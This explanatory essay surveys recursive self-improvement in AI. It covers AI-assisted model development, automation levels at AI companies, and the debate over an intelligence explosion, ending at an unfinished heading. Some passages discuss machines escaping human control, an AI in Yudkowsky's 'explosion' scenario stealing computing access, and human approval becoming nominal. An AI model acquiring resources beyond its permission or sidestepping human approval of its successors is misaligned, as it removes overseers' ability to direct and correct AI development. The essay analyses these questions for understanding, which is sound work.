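# Recursive self-improvement in AI, with and without people in the loop

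## What recursive self-improvement means and where people fit in it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then contributes more to building the next one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the name to a 2001 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Good imagined machines doing all the work, but at AI companies today, people and models share it. Models write code, run experiments and help make training data for the next model, while employees choose the goals and decide what to keep.

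A loop is full when AI designs, builds, tests and approves its successor without any human work or decisions. It is partial when AI does some or most of the work and people still do, direct or approve the rest. The distinction matters for safety as well as speed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because nobody yet knows how reliably an AI's behavior will match what people want. His warning presupposes that recursive self-improvement with oversight is possible, so it matters which work people keep.

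### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the output.

The company first collects, filters or generates data, including text, code and other material. In pretraining, the network learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in this data. Its average error is called the loss, so a lower loss means better prediction. Post-training comes next and mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring signal strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan describes post-training as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

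All of this uses computing power, or "compute". How much a company gets from its compute depends on its algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the methods for training it. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given capability needs, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has increased by a factor of 700 since 2019, based on the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year.

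Better algorithms come mainly from trial and error. Researchers test a change on small models, keep it if it helps, and check whether the benefit holds at larger scale. These experiments use chips that could otherwise train the final model or run existing models (inference). When the final model is ready, the company tests what it can do and how dangerous it is, then decides whether to release it.

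Real training doesn't divide neatly into two stages, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Outsiders also know the general steps of training much better than the quantities involved. According to Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size, parameter count or training time of several of their largest systems.

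### How a finished model speeds up the next one

AI can take over part of nearly every step just described. In small early cases that Ord mentions, researchers used AI in 2016 to find better procedures for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a faster way of multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in neural networks. Such help has since become routine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the change at the company. Until 2023 people wrote everything. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. AI can also improve the data. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it plausible that models which reason at length are already producing better training material for their successors.

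The "self" in the name is therefore used loosely. A model usually helps to make a new model rather than rewriting its own files, and Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement.

A better model can speed up the development of its successor through software, chips or money. It can find better algorithms or make better data, so the next model gets more out of the same chips. It can also help design or manufacture better hardware. A more useful model also earns more money, which the company or its investors can spend on more chips, data and research.

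Genewein and colleagues estimate how much each of these levers has moved. Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The three rates multiply because a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more chips. Their product is a little over 11, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold increase each year in "effective compute". People mostly drove this progress, and the figures don't show how much AI now contributes to each lever.

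The software route is the fastest because a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. Ord defines the amount of AI labor as computing power times the efficiency with which AI uses it, so doubling the efficiency lets the same data center run twice as many AI researchers. The other factor is the generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip around the loop takes. For software, this is the time needed to test ideas and train a model. For chips, it is the time needed to design, manufacture and install the hardware and find the electricity to run it. The money route adds the wait for customers to pay and for construction to finish.

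The hardware route is slow, but its effect can still be large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months, because of both better chips and more spending. The software route also depends on hardware, since experiments need chips. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and connection bandwidth among the things that could limit progress, however clever the models become.

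### Three definitions

Writers often mean different things by RSI, so some apparent disagreements about whether it has begun are only about the definition.

The narrowest current definition comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic. It defines RSI as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and treats anything less as a step on the way. Favaro and Clark describe one future in which AI does most of the development and the gains compound, while people continue to set research directions and judge results. By their definition, that would be a partial loop rather than RSI.

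Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. The gains may grow explosively, raise the pace of progress by some fixed multiple, or dwindle. By this definition, RSI began years ago, and the interesting question is what kind of growth it will produce.

Cunningham and colleagues found the term used so inconsistently that they set it aside. They ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning whether AI alone could keep AI progress speeding up with the number of researchers and the stock of chips held fixed. They also separate what AI could do from what a company lets it do. Research is automatable, in their terms, once AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still hold the jobs because companies adopt new tools slowly or because regulation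 requires human involvement.

Most writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but nobody expects a real laboratory to show it.

So Favaro and Clark define RSI by who does the work, Ord by whether AI feeds into its own improvement at all, and Cunningham and colleagues look at whether the pace keeps rising. These can come apart. Suppose two laboratories each have a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, and each needs twelve months to double its algorithmic efficiency. (The numbers are invented.)

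In one laboratory, AI does all the work. Each doubling gives the laboratory twice as much AI labor, but the one after it takes two and a half times as much work because the easy ideas are gone. The next doubling takes fifteen months and the following one nearly nineteen, so improvement is slowing down even though the loop is fully automated.

In the other laboratory, people choose every experiment and approve every result, and AI does the rest. Each doubling makes the combined team only one and a half times as productive. But the laboratory's problems get harder more gradually, so each doubling takes just 1.2 times as much work as the last. This partial loop therefore speeds up, with the second doubling taking under ten months and the third under eight.

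Given equally hard problems, the laboratory without people would probably have the advantage. But the share of the work that AI does is not enough to predict whether progress will accelerate. That depends on whether productivity rises faster than the problems get harder, which can change over time. If people cannot direct and approve work any faster, their share becomes the bottleneck and the speed-up fades. Cunningham and colleagues allow for acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then stops.

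A partial loop has already gained speed at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI help with some 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate does not show that the speed-up would continue if Anthropic stopped adding chips, as a "self-sustaining" loop would require.

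### What people still do

"Partial" can describe a researcher who asks a chatbot about a bug or one who reads a summary of what a thousand agents did overnight. Epoch AI proposes a more precise vocabulary, modeled on O*NET, the American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O*NET is much too coarse for this purpose, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and sorted them into six phases.

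*Decide* means choosing which questions and ideas to pursue. *Design* means turning an idea into an experiment. *Build* means producing the code, data and infrastructure the experiment needs. *Run* includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the models that serve customers stable. *Analyze* means working out what the results show, and *communicate* means telling the people who need to know. Then a person or an AI system decides what to try next.

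Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 according to how much of it AI does. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own measurements and labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Everything, in much the same way as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
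| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The list might also become outdated, because future AI systems could make progress in ways very unlike human research, and some tasks could disappear. For example, agents with better ways of sharing results may never need to write a memo. Still, the scale is precise enough to describe the present. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that in August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's measured AI research and development but did none of it with full autonomy.

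What a level means depends on the phase. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as where research should go. That is true of AL4 in the *decide* phase, but in the *build* phase AL4 can mean just that AI produced a piece of software an engineer asked for. Anthropic described roughly this split in June, when it said that Claude could work out how to solve a loosely specified problem but remained far behind people at choosing which problems to solve.

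A researcher might suspect that a stricter filter on the training text would produce a better model, and ask an agent to find out. The agent writes the filter, trains one small model with it and one without, and reports that the filter helps. The researcher reads the report, checks a few things that look odd, and agrees to use the filter in the next big training run. In this experiment, the agent does the work, while the researcher directs it by picking the question and approves the result.

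Doing, directing and approving the work are jobs that a company can hand to AI separately. Up to AL2, people do most of the work. At AL3 they direct it closely, and at AL4 they state the goal, steer when necessary and approve the output. An AI that picked the question itself would take over directing as well, but she could still refuse to put its filter into the big run. The loop is full only when nobody needs to do, direct or approve anything.

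AI need not take over the jobs in that order, either. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer already reads every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged, so AI has a part in approval while people still set the direction.

Approval is also the easiest of the three to keep in name only. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A researcher who signs off on a report she cannot follow has control over the research but does not understand it. According to the paper, automation could improve oversight or weaken it. Automation frees time for checking, and agents leave extensive logs. But agents also produce more work to check, and people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it.

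Even AL5 on every task would not necessarily produce a full loop. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reads AL5 as autonomy over a task, which is less than an AI building its successor. He expects AI to take over the tasks people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the work between those tasks, which the process still needs but is hard to write down. A list of sixty tasks would leave that work out, so a company could automate everything on the list and still need someone to decide what the results were for.

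## The original argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion describes a full loop, in which people have nothing left to do once the first sufficiently clever machine exists. Good first made the argument in a lecture to IBM researchers in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined that people would build a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result could be utopia or human extinction, depending on how the machines handled things, so Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving people.

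The better-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition when they quote the sentence. François Chollet, an AI researcher who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, kept it in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which survives in the Lifeboat Foundation's copy.

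Good's argument has five steps, one of which he never stated:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. *(Unstated)* Each machine can improve on itself by enough to keep the process going.
5. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Ord points out that even the idea of repeating the process is only implicit in Good's text. The first repetition is easy to defend. If people designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. But this reasoning doesn't establish how large the gains will be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable, which designs one 5% more capable than itself, and the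 gain keeps halving. Every machine surpasses its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first.

In 1959 Good expected the world to pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many, because he thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". He turned out to be wrong about this. AI became useful for research long before it could do the research alone, which is why partial loops exist.

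### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a "defeater" prevents this. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed.

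The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction is not extendible because, as he notes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Companies have improved their models this way, so the step looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

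To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers adds a premise missing from Good's argument. He calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine over those 49 generations.

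Whether the argument works depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that anyone can take a scale on which the argument works and convert it to one on which the argument fails, for instance by taking logarithms. He therefore offers a version that replaces intelligence with two capacities. One can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and the other is something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises with the first. This version is closer to what happens at an AI company, but it could also fail if programming ability grew rapidly while other abilities stayed roughly where they were.

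Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that gains stay large through many rounds. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could themselves design machines, the ability that the argument needs each generation to pass on.

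Thorstad is right about the example, and Chalmers never claimed to have a proof. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), he answered 26 commentaries, called the proportionality thesis "the key issue", and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences: teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who would train still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers thinks the brain's limited capacity would probably cause diminishing returns. A defender of Good's argument has to show that designing AI is different.

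His fallback argument is that even if machines stop getting more intelligent, faster hardware and more copies could produce much of the same effect. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in years. But thinking faster helps a researcher less when they have to wait for a training run to finish.

Chalmers considered a lack of motivation the most likely defeater. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ might decide against building its successor. In his scheme, a company's insistence on human approval would count as a defeater rather than a refutation of the argument. He wasn't sure that such restraint would last. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not block the technology, for fear that a foreign power would get it first.

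### Yudkowsky and the returns on thinking

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for an initial AI that is slightly better than people at general problem-solving and starts designing better AIs. By 2017, when he wrote *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he regarded self-improvement as only one part of the broader question of how capability grows with more resources and more work on the design.

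In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already recast Good's missing premise as a problem about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He calls the amount of additional thinking it gains from this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to *k* further neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. The immediate neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If they alone had given a *k*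 of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky warns that uranium isn't intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy, but the delayed neutrons illustrate one kind of partial loop well. If AI's own contributions fall just short of sustaining the acceleration and human work makes up the difference, progress keeps growing, but the speed of the human work limits its pace. If AI later became able to sustain the acceleration alone, the pace could change abruptly even though its abilities had improved only slightly.

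He sets out three possibilities. In a "fizzle", most problems require exponentially more work for each equal step of improvement. If a million units of work produce a gain of six, adding those six units to the next million makes almost no difference, so reinvestment is pointless. In a "combustion", returns are slightly above one and AI speeds up the economy gradually. In an "explosion", returns are well above one and the AI can reinvest them quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to far more computers.

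Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He also notes that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

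Yudkowsky calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence counts against the most pessimistic view, in which intelligence becomes exponentially harder to increase from the start. But natural selection and a machine learning team search in very different ways, so the fossil record can't be used to estimate the return on the next idea for training a network. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would prove it wrong.

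### Bostrom's crossover point

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

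At first, all the effort to improve an AI system comes from outside the system, and a company that wants faster progress must hire more people or buy more machines. The system contributes more as it becomes more capable. Bostrom calls the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement the crossover. Each gain then adds directly to the effort behind the next one. People may still do much of the work at this point, so a loop can pass the crossover while still partial.

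Growth afterward depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in step with intelligence, growth is exponential, possibly at a modest rate. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad reports that on those assumptions intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. Bostrom thought the real transition would probably take between minutes and years.

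To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that computer systems had been doubling in capability about every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites an estimate that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up only by spending vastly more on it. More transistors also do not mean proportionately more intelligence. The historical record therefore suggests that recalcitrance was rising, which removes the support for Bostrom's most dramatic forecast. This objection does not rule out the crossover, because progress can speed up even while improvements get harder.

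Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low just when it mattered. An AI could quickly absorb existing knowledge, such as the contents of the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that it has taken us only so far. That reply seems too quick, since no person has read more than a tiny fraction of it. Thorstad is more convincing about Bostrom's suggestion that a single clever software insight might be all that separates us from superintelligence, which is possible, but Bostrom gave no evidence for it.

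### One system or the whole economy

Even if the returns are high, they need not go to one machine. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in blog posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky from 2008, which were later collected as a book. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which sells almost nothing and uses its tools only to make better tools until it is ready to take over the world, a plan investors would be right to doubt. His real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make it better at building tools. The laboratory invented the mouse but never got ahead of the rest of the industry.

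Yudkowsky calls Hanson's position the "combustion" case, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed his summary of it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades because billions of people make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds. In this case, a single AI would be a tiny part of that economy, so AI would improve mostly through work done across the wider economy. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later defended a gradual takeoff too. A gradual takeoff could still be fast, since Hanson estimated that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

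The best reply is that large groups of people pool their abilities badly. In his answer to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters. Copies of an AI could share what they know far more directly than people on a forum, so one well-coordinated system might do what a whole field of separate researchers cannot.

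This shows that numbers alone don't decide the contest, but not that one AI would outpace an industry whose competitors all have similar AIs. Several companies now run partial self-improvement loops at the same time. Hanson's objection therefore counts much more against a single system seizing a huge lead than against fast progress overall, since an intelligence explosion could be spread across several companies.

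Hanson also objected to Chalmers that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that people would become vastly more intelligent anyway, since IQ scores had been rising by three points a decade and culture was developing as well. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which would make people very clever but not put them as far above us as we are above mice.

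### Chollet on environments and the pace of science

Chollet denies that a machine could raise its intelligence indefinitely by adjusting its own brain. He argues that a mind works only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He adds that if brainpower were the main limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world.

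MIRI's reply answers the essay almost sentence by sentence. Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but points out that it may not need much. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days without studying any human games and far surpassed the best human play. He also argues that clever people all have much the same kind of brain. Nobody has ever had one a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from their careers about a machine that did. Similarly, the fact that the smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket would not have shown that people could never reach the Moon.

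AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than it first appears. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and gets the result of each one immediately, but an AI trying to improve AI has to train models to find out whether its ideas work, which takes chips and time. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster, because their experiments would not keep pace. His guess includes the sort of bottleneck Chollet has in mind and still leaves an enormous speed-up.

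Chollet's strongest objection is to Good's comparison of a machine with "any man however clever". No individual can build a frontier model. Thousands of people do it together, using tools and knowledge they inherited, so a machine could outthink each of them and still be worse at developing AI than the company they work for. Yudkowsky replies that machines have already surpassed everything civilization knew about chess and Go. This refutes any general rule that a machine can't outdo a civilization, but it doesn't settle whether one can do so in AI research. A better reply to Chollet is that a company can run many copies of a model, so the relevant comparison is between an organization of people and an organization of machines.

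Chollet also argues from the history of science. Science improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet a growing scientific workforce has produced only steady progress. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from the AI Podcast, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but says it doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

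Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science. He blames bureaucracy and human brains, which can't hold a whole field and have to start from nothing in each generation. An AI might avoid both problems. But he rejects Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice. World GDP has grown exponentially despite endless bottlenecks, because people found ways around them. That is a good counterexample, but it offers little support for an explosion, since Yudkowsky had earlier used the steady exponential growth of the world economy to illustrate combustion rather than an explosion.

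Whether progress is "linear" also depends on how it is measured. A laboratory that doubles its algorithmic efficiency every year makes linear progress measured in doublings, but exponential progress measured in the work its chips can do. To predict whether the loop will accelerate, we need to know how much additional research each advance makes possible. We cannot learn this from Chollet's history of physics, because discoveries in physics seldom increase the number of physicists.

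### Thorstad on the growth premise

Thorstad accepts that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. For example, a well-known model from 1960 fitted the growth of world population and projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but near the end of that year the population is a little over eight billion.

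Thorstad doubts the argument mainly because ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the shallow, easily fooled fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. Ideas would still get harder to find if an AI did the research. Thorstad is surely right about this, but the defenders' models often include it already, as he acknowledges. An AI that gets better at research also adds to the total research effort.

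Thorstad then turns to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the last tenth can't be reduced, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations are also hard to speed up, and transistors are already so small that quantum effects interfere with them. Thorstad adds that software may be close to its best possible performance, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has risen 700-fold since 2019, which suggests that there was plenty of room for improvement until recently. Even a tenfold speed-up in AI research would fit ten years of progress into one. That is far short of the runaway growth Thorstad argues against, but most people would still consider it explosive.

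Finally, he observes that huge increases in computing power have led to only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength.

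But Elo is the kind of scale Chalmers warned about. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time. Its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and neither scale measures how much better the program has become at making chess programs. Thorstad has shown that the defenders lack evidence for decades of runaway growth, but not that the returns are too low for a shorter burst.

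### What argument can settle and what it can't

Parts of Good's case are true by definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at design. It also follows logically that if each generation improves on the last by at least some fixed percentage, enough generations will reach any given level. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller gains would reach a limit, Chalmers could fairly reply that his definitions required a minimum gain each time. Whether real machines will achieve that minimum is an empirical question.

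Researchers have to measure how much better a successor each generation can build, how much harder each improvement is than the one before, and how long each cycle takes. They also have to find out whether an AI that outperforms any single researcher can outperform a whole company, and whether gains in programming carry over to other abilities. The answers may change as the process continues. Returns that are high enough to sustain it for ten generations can be too low for the eleventh, so an early measurement is weak evidence about how the process ends.

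Good also assumed that people would set the machine to work and then stand aside. People have not yet decided whether they will do this, so no one can prove it by logic, and measurements can at best support a forecast.

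## Arguments that people will, or should, stay in the loop

I. J. Good imagined a machine that could improve on its own design without people once it was running. Other writers expect people to keep doing part of the work, and some think people should stay involved even if AI no longer needs them. If AI learns to do everything people do at a laboratory, the expectation will prove wrong, but keeping people involved could still help if companies chose to do it.

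### People who build their own tools

Engelbart, whose laboratory Hanson used as a cautionary example, described a loop with people in it three years before Good's better-known paper. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wanted to make people better at solving complex problems. He chose to help computer programmers first because it is easy to tell whether a program works, and because the researchers building the new tools would be programming too. Whatever helped programmers would therefore also help the researchers build the next tool. He called this the "regenerative" feature of his plan and later, in *A Call to Action*, a bootstrapping strategy.

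He proposed giving four to six people the single job of finding ways to get better at that job. They would build tools quickly and roughly, using each one to make the next. If a year or so passed without obvious gains, they should switch to more careful scientific methods. If the gains did come, he thought the research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

The plan improves almost everything around the person but leaves the brain much the same. A guide by the Doug Engelbart Institute explains that he treated people, their language, their tools and their trained methods as one system, which researchers could redesign as a whole. Engelbart also wrote a scene in which the balance between person and computer begins to shift. In this imagined demonstration, a researcher called Joe defines a new concept by answering the computer's questions, and remarks that the computer is now "in the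 executive seat". Joe's colleagues used to label their work so that the computer could navigate it, and now the computer labels it for them. In the fiction, three people working like this are perhaps ten times as effective as three without computers.

Engelbart wanted to augment people rather than automate their work. He gave no reason why people's share of the work couldn't shrink, though in 1962 he hardly needed to. He proposed starting with programmers because their work is easy to check, but that now makes it easier to automate, since it is also easy to train AI on.

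### Whether the acceleration starts while people still work

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the real thing, so someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is great at it. He expected companies to use the mediocre one alongside their researchers, which would speed up progress while people still did much of the work.

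The argument also implies that the handover from people to AI would be uneventful. AI working alone should take over the work of improving AI when it is only a little faster than people, before it becomes far faster.

Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual, or "slow", if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% when he wrote, so even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

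In a written debate about Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but denied that its effects are only slightly smaller. He argued that no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin, and that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano's essay had already answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that a small change to an ape's brain still produced an enormous gain in generality, so such changes exist and AI developers could run into one.

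He also returned to the comparison with nuclear reactors, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different behavior. He thought the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

The reactor comparison helps Christiano more than Yudkowsky allows. Even a factor below one multiplies whatever comes in from outside. Suppose people make one advance, AI uses it to make *k* further advances, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. The total is

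1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.5, each human advance turns into two. At 0.9 it turns into ten, and at 0.99 into a hundred. A company would notice the speed-up long before *k* reached one, and all of it would still depend on people supplying the original advances. (Real research is messier, since *k* would change as ideas got harder to find and models got better.)

How long this stage lasts depends on how quickly *k* rises, which we can't work out from Christiano's argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The review compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still steep.

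So far, events at AI companies favor Christiano's view. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is what a mediocre self-improver working alongside people would produce. World output is harder to use as a test, because Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from changing the economy much until very late, and that could happen even if research sped up gradually. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect a partial loop first, but not to expect it to last.

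### Improvement spread over many systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that progress needs a self-improving machine. AI research consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks that different AI systems can automate. One might search for better network designs while another tests code. Together they speed up the development of AI, including systems for new purposes, although none rewrites itself. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described it as "something like recursive improvement", without an agent that strives to become more intelligent.

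He distinguishes participating in research from guiding and monitoring it, and argues that people can guide and monitor from outside the central research loop. Oversight therefore need not slow the loop. For example, an employee could set goals in the morning and read the results in the evening without delaying the thousand experiments run in between.

This partial loop involves people the least. They stay in it by leaving the fast part of the process, which works only if the employee can still understand what she reads in the evening. Drexler expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one frontier model can now write code, run experiments and criticize the results. A company can still confine a general model to narrow roles, but the model's limits no longer make this necessary.

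In Drexler's account, people guide AI services because the services exist to meet human goals. His argument doesn't rely on any research task that only people can do. It is a claim about authority, which people could keep after losing every advantage in skill, or lose while they still have some.

### Friction and research taste

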